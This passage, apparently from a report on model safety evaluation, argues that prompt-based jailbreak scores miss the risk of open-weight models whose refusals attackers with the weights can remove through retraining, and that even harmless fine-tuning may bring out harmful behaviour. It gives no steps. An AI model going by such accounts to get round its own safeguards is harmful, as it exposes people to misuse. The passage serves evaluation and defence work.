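In all these comparisons, the attacker can only write prompts or plant text for the model to read. An attacker who holds the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so defences against tampering can only make removing them harder.

Suppose jailbreaks succeed 10% of the time against Model A and 80% against Model B. If a criminal removes the refusals from both, each will answer nearly everything, so Model A's resistance to jailbreaks no longer matters, and the criminal will prefer whichever model gives better help. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks relatively well in CAISI's assessment, but it was also probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, so it may have been the most dangerous one for this kind of misuse.

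Models can differ in how much dangerous knowledge they contain and how much work it takes to modify them, but prompt-based tests measure neither. Removing dangerous material from the training data may reduce that knowledge, though Casper and colleagues cite one attempt on gpt-oss that didn't work.

The measured gaps still matter to deployers such as the bank and the law firm, whose attackers have no access to the weights, and to hosts that rent out access. The relevant score for each is the one measured with its own system prompt, languages, compression and filters.

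Many deployers also retrain models on their own data. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless retraining can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model. A bank that trains a robust model on its customer-service records therefore needs to test the adapted copy, because the developer measured its published score on the original weights.
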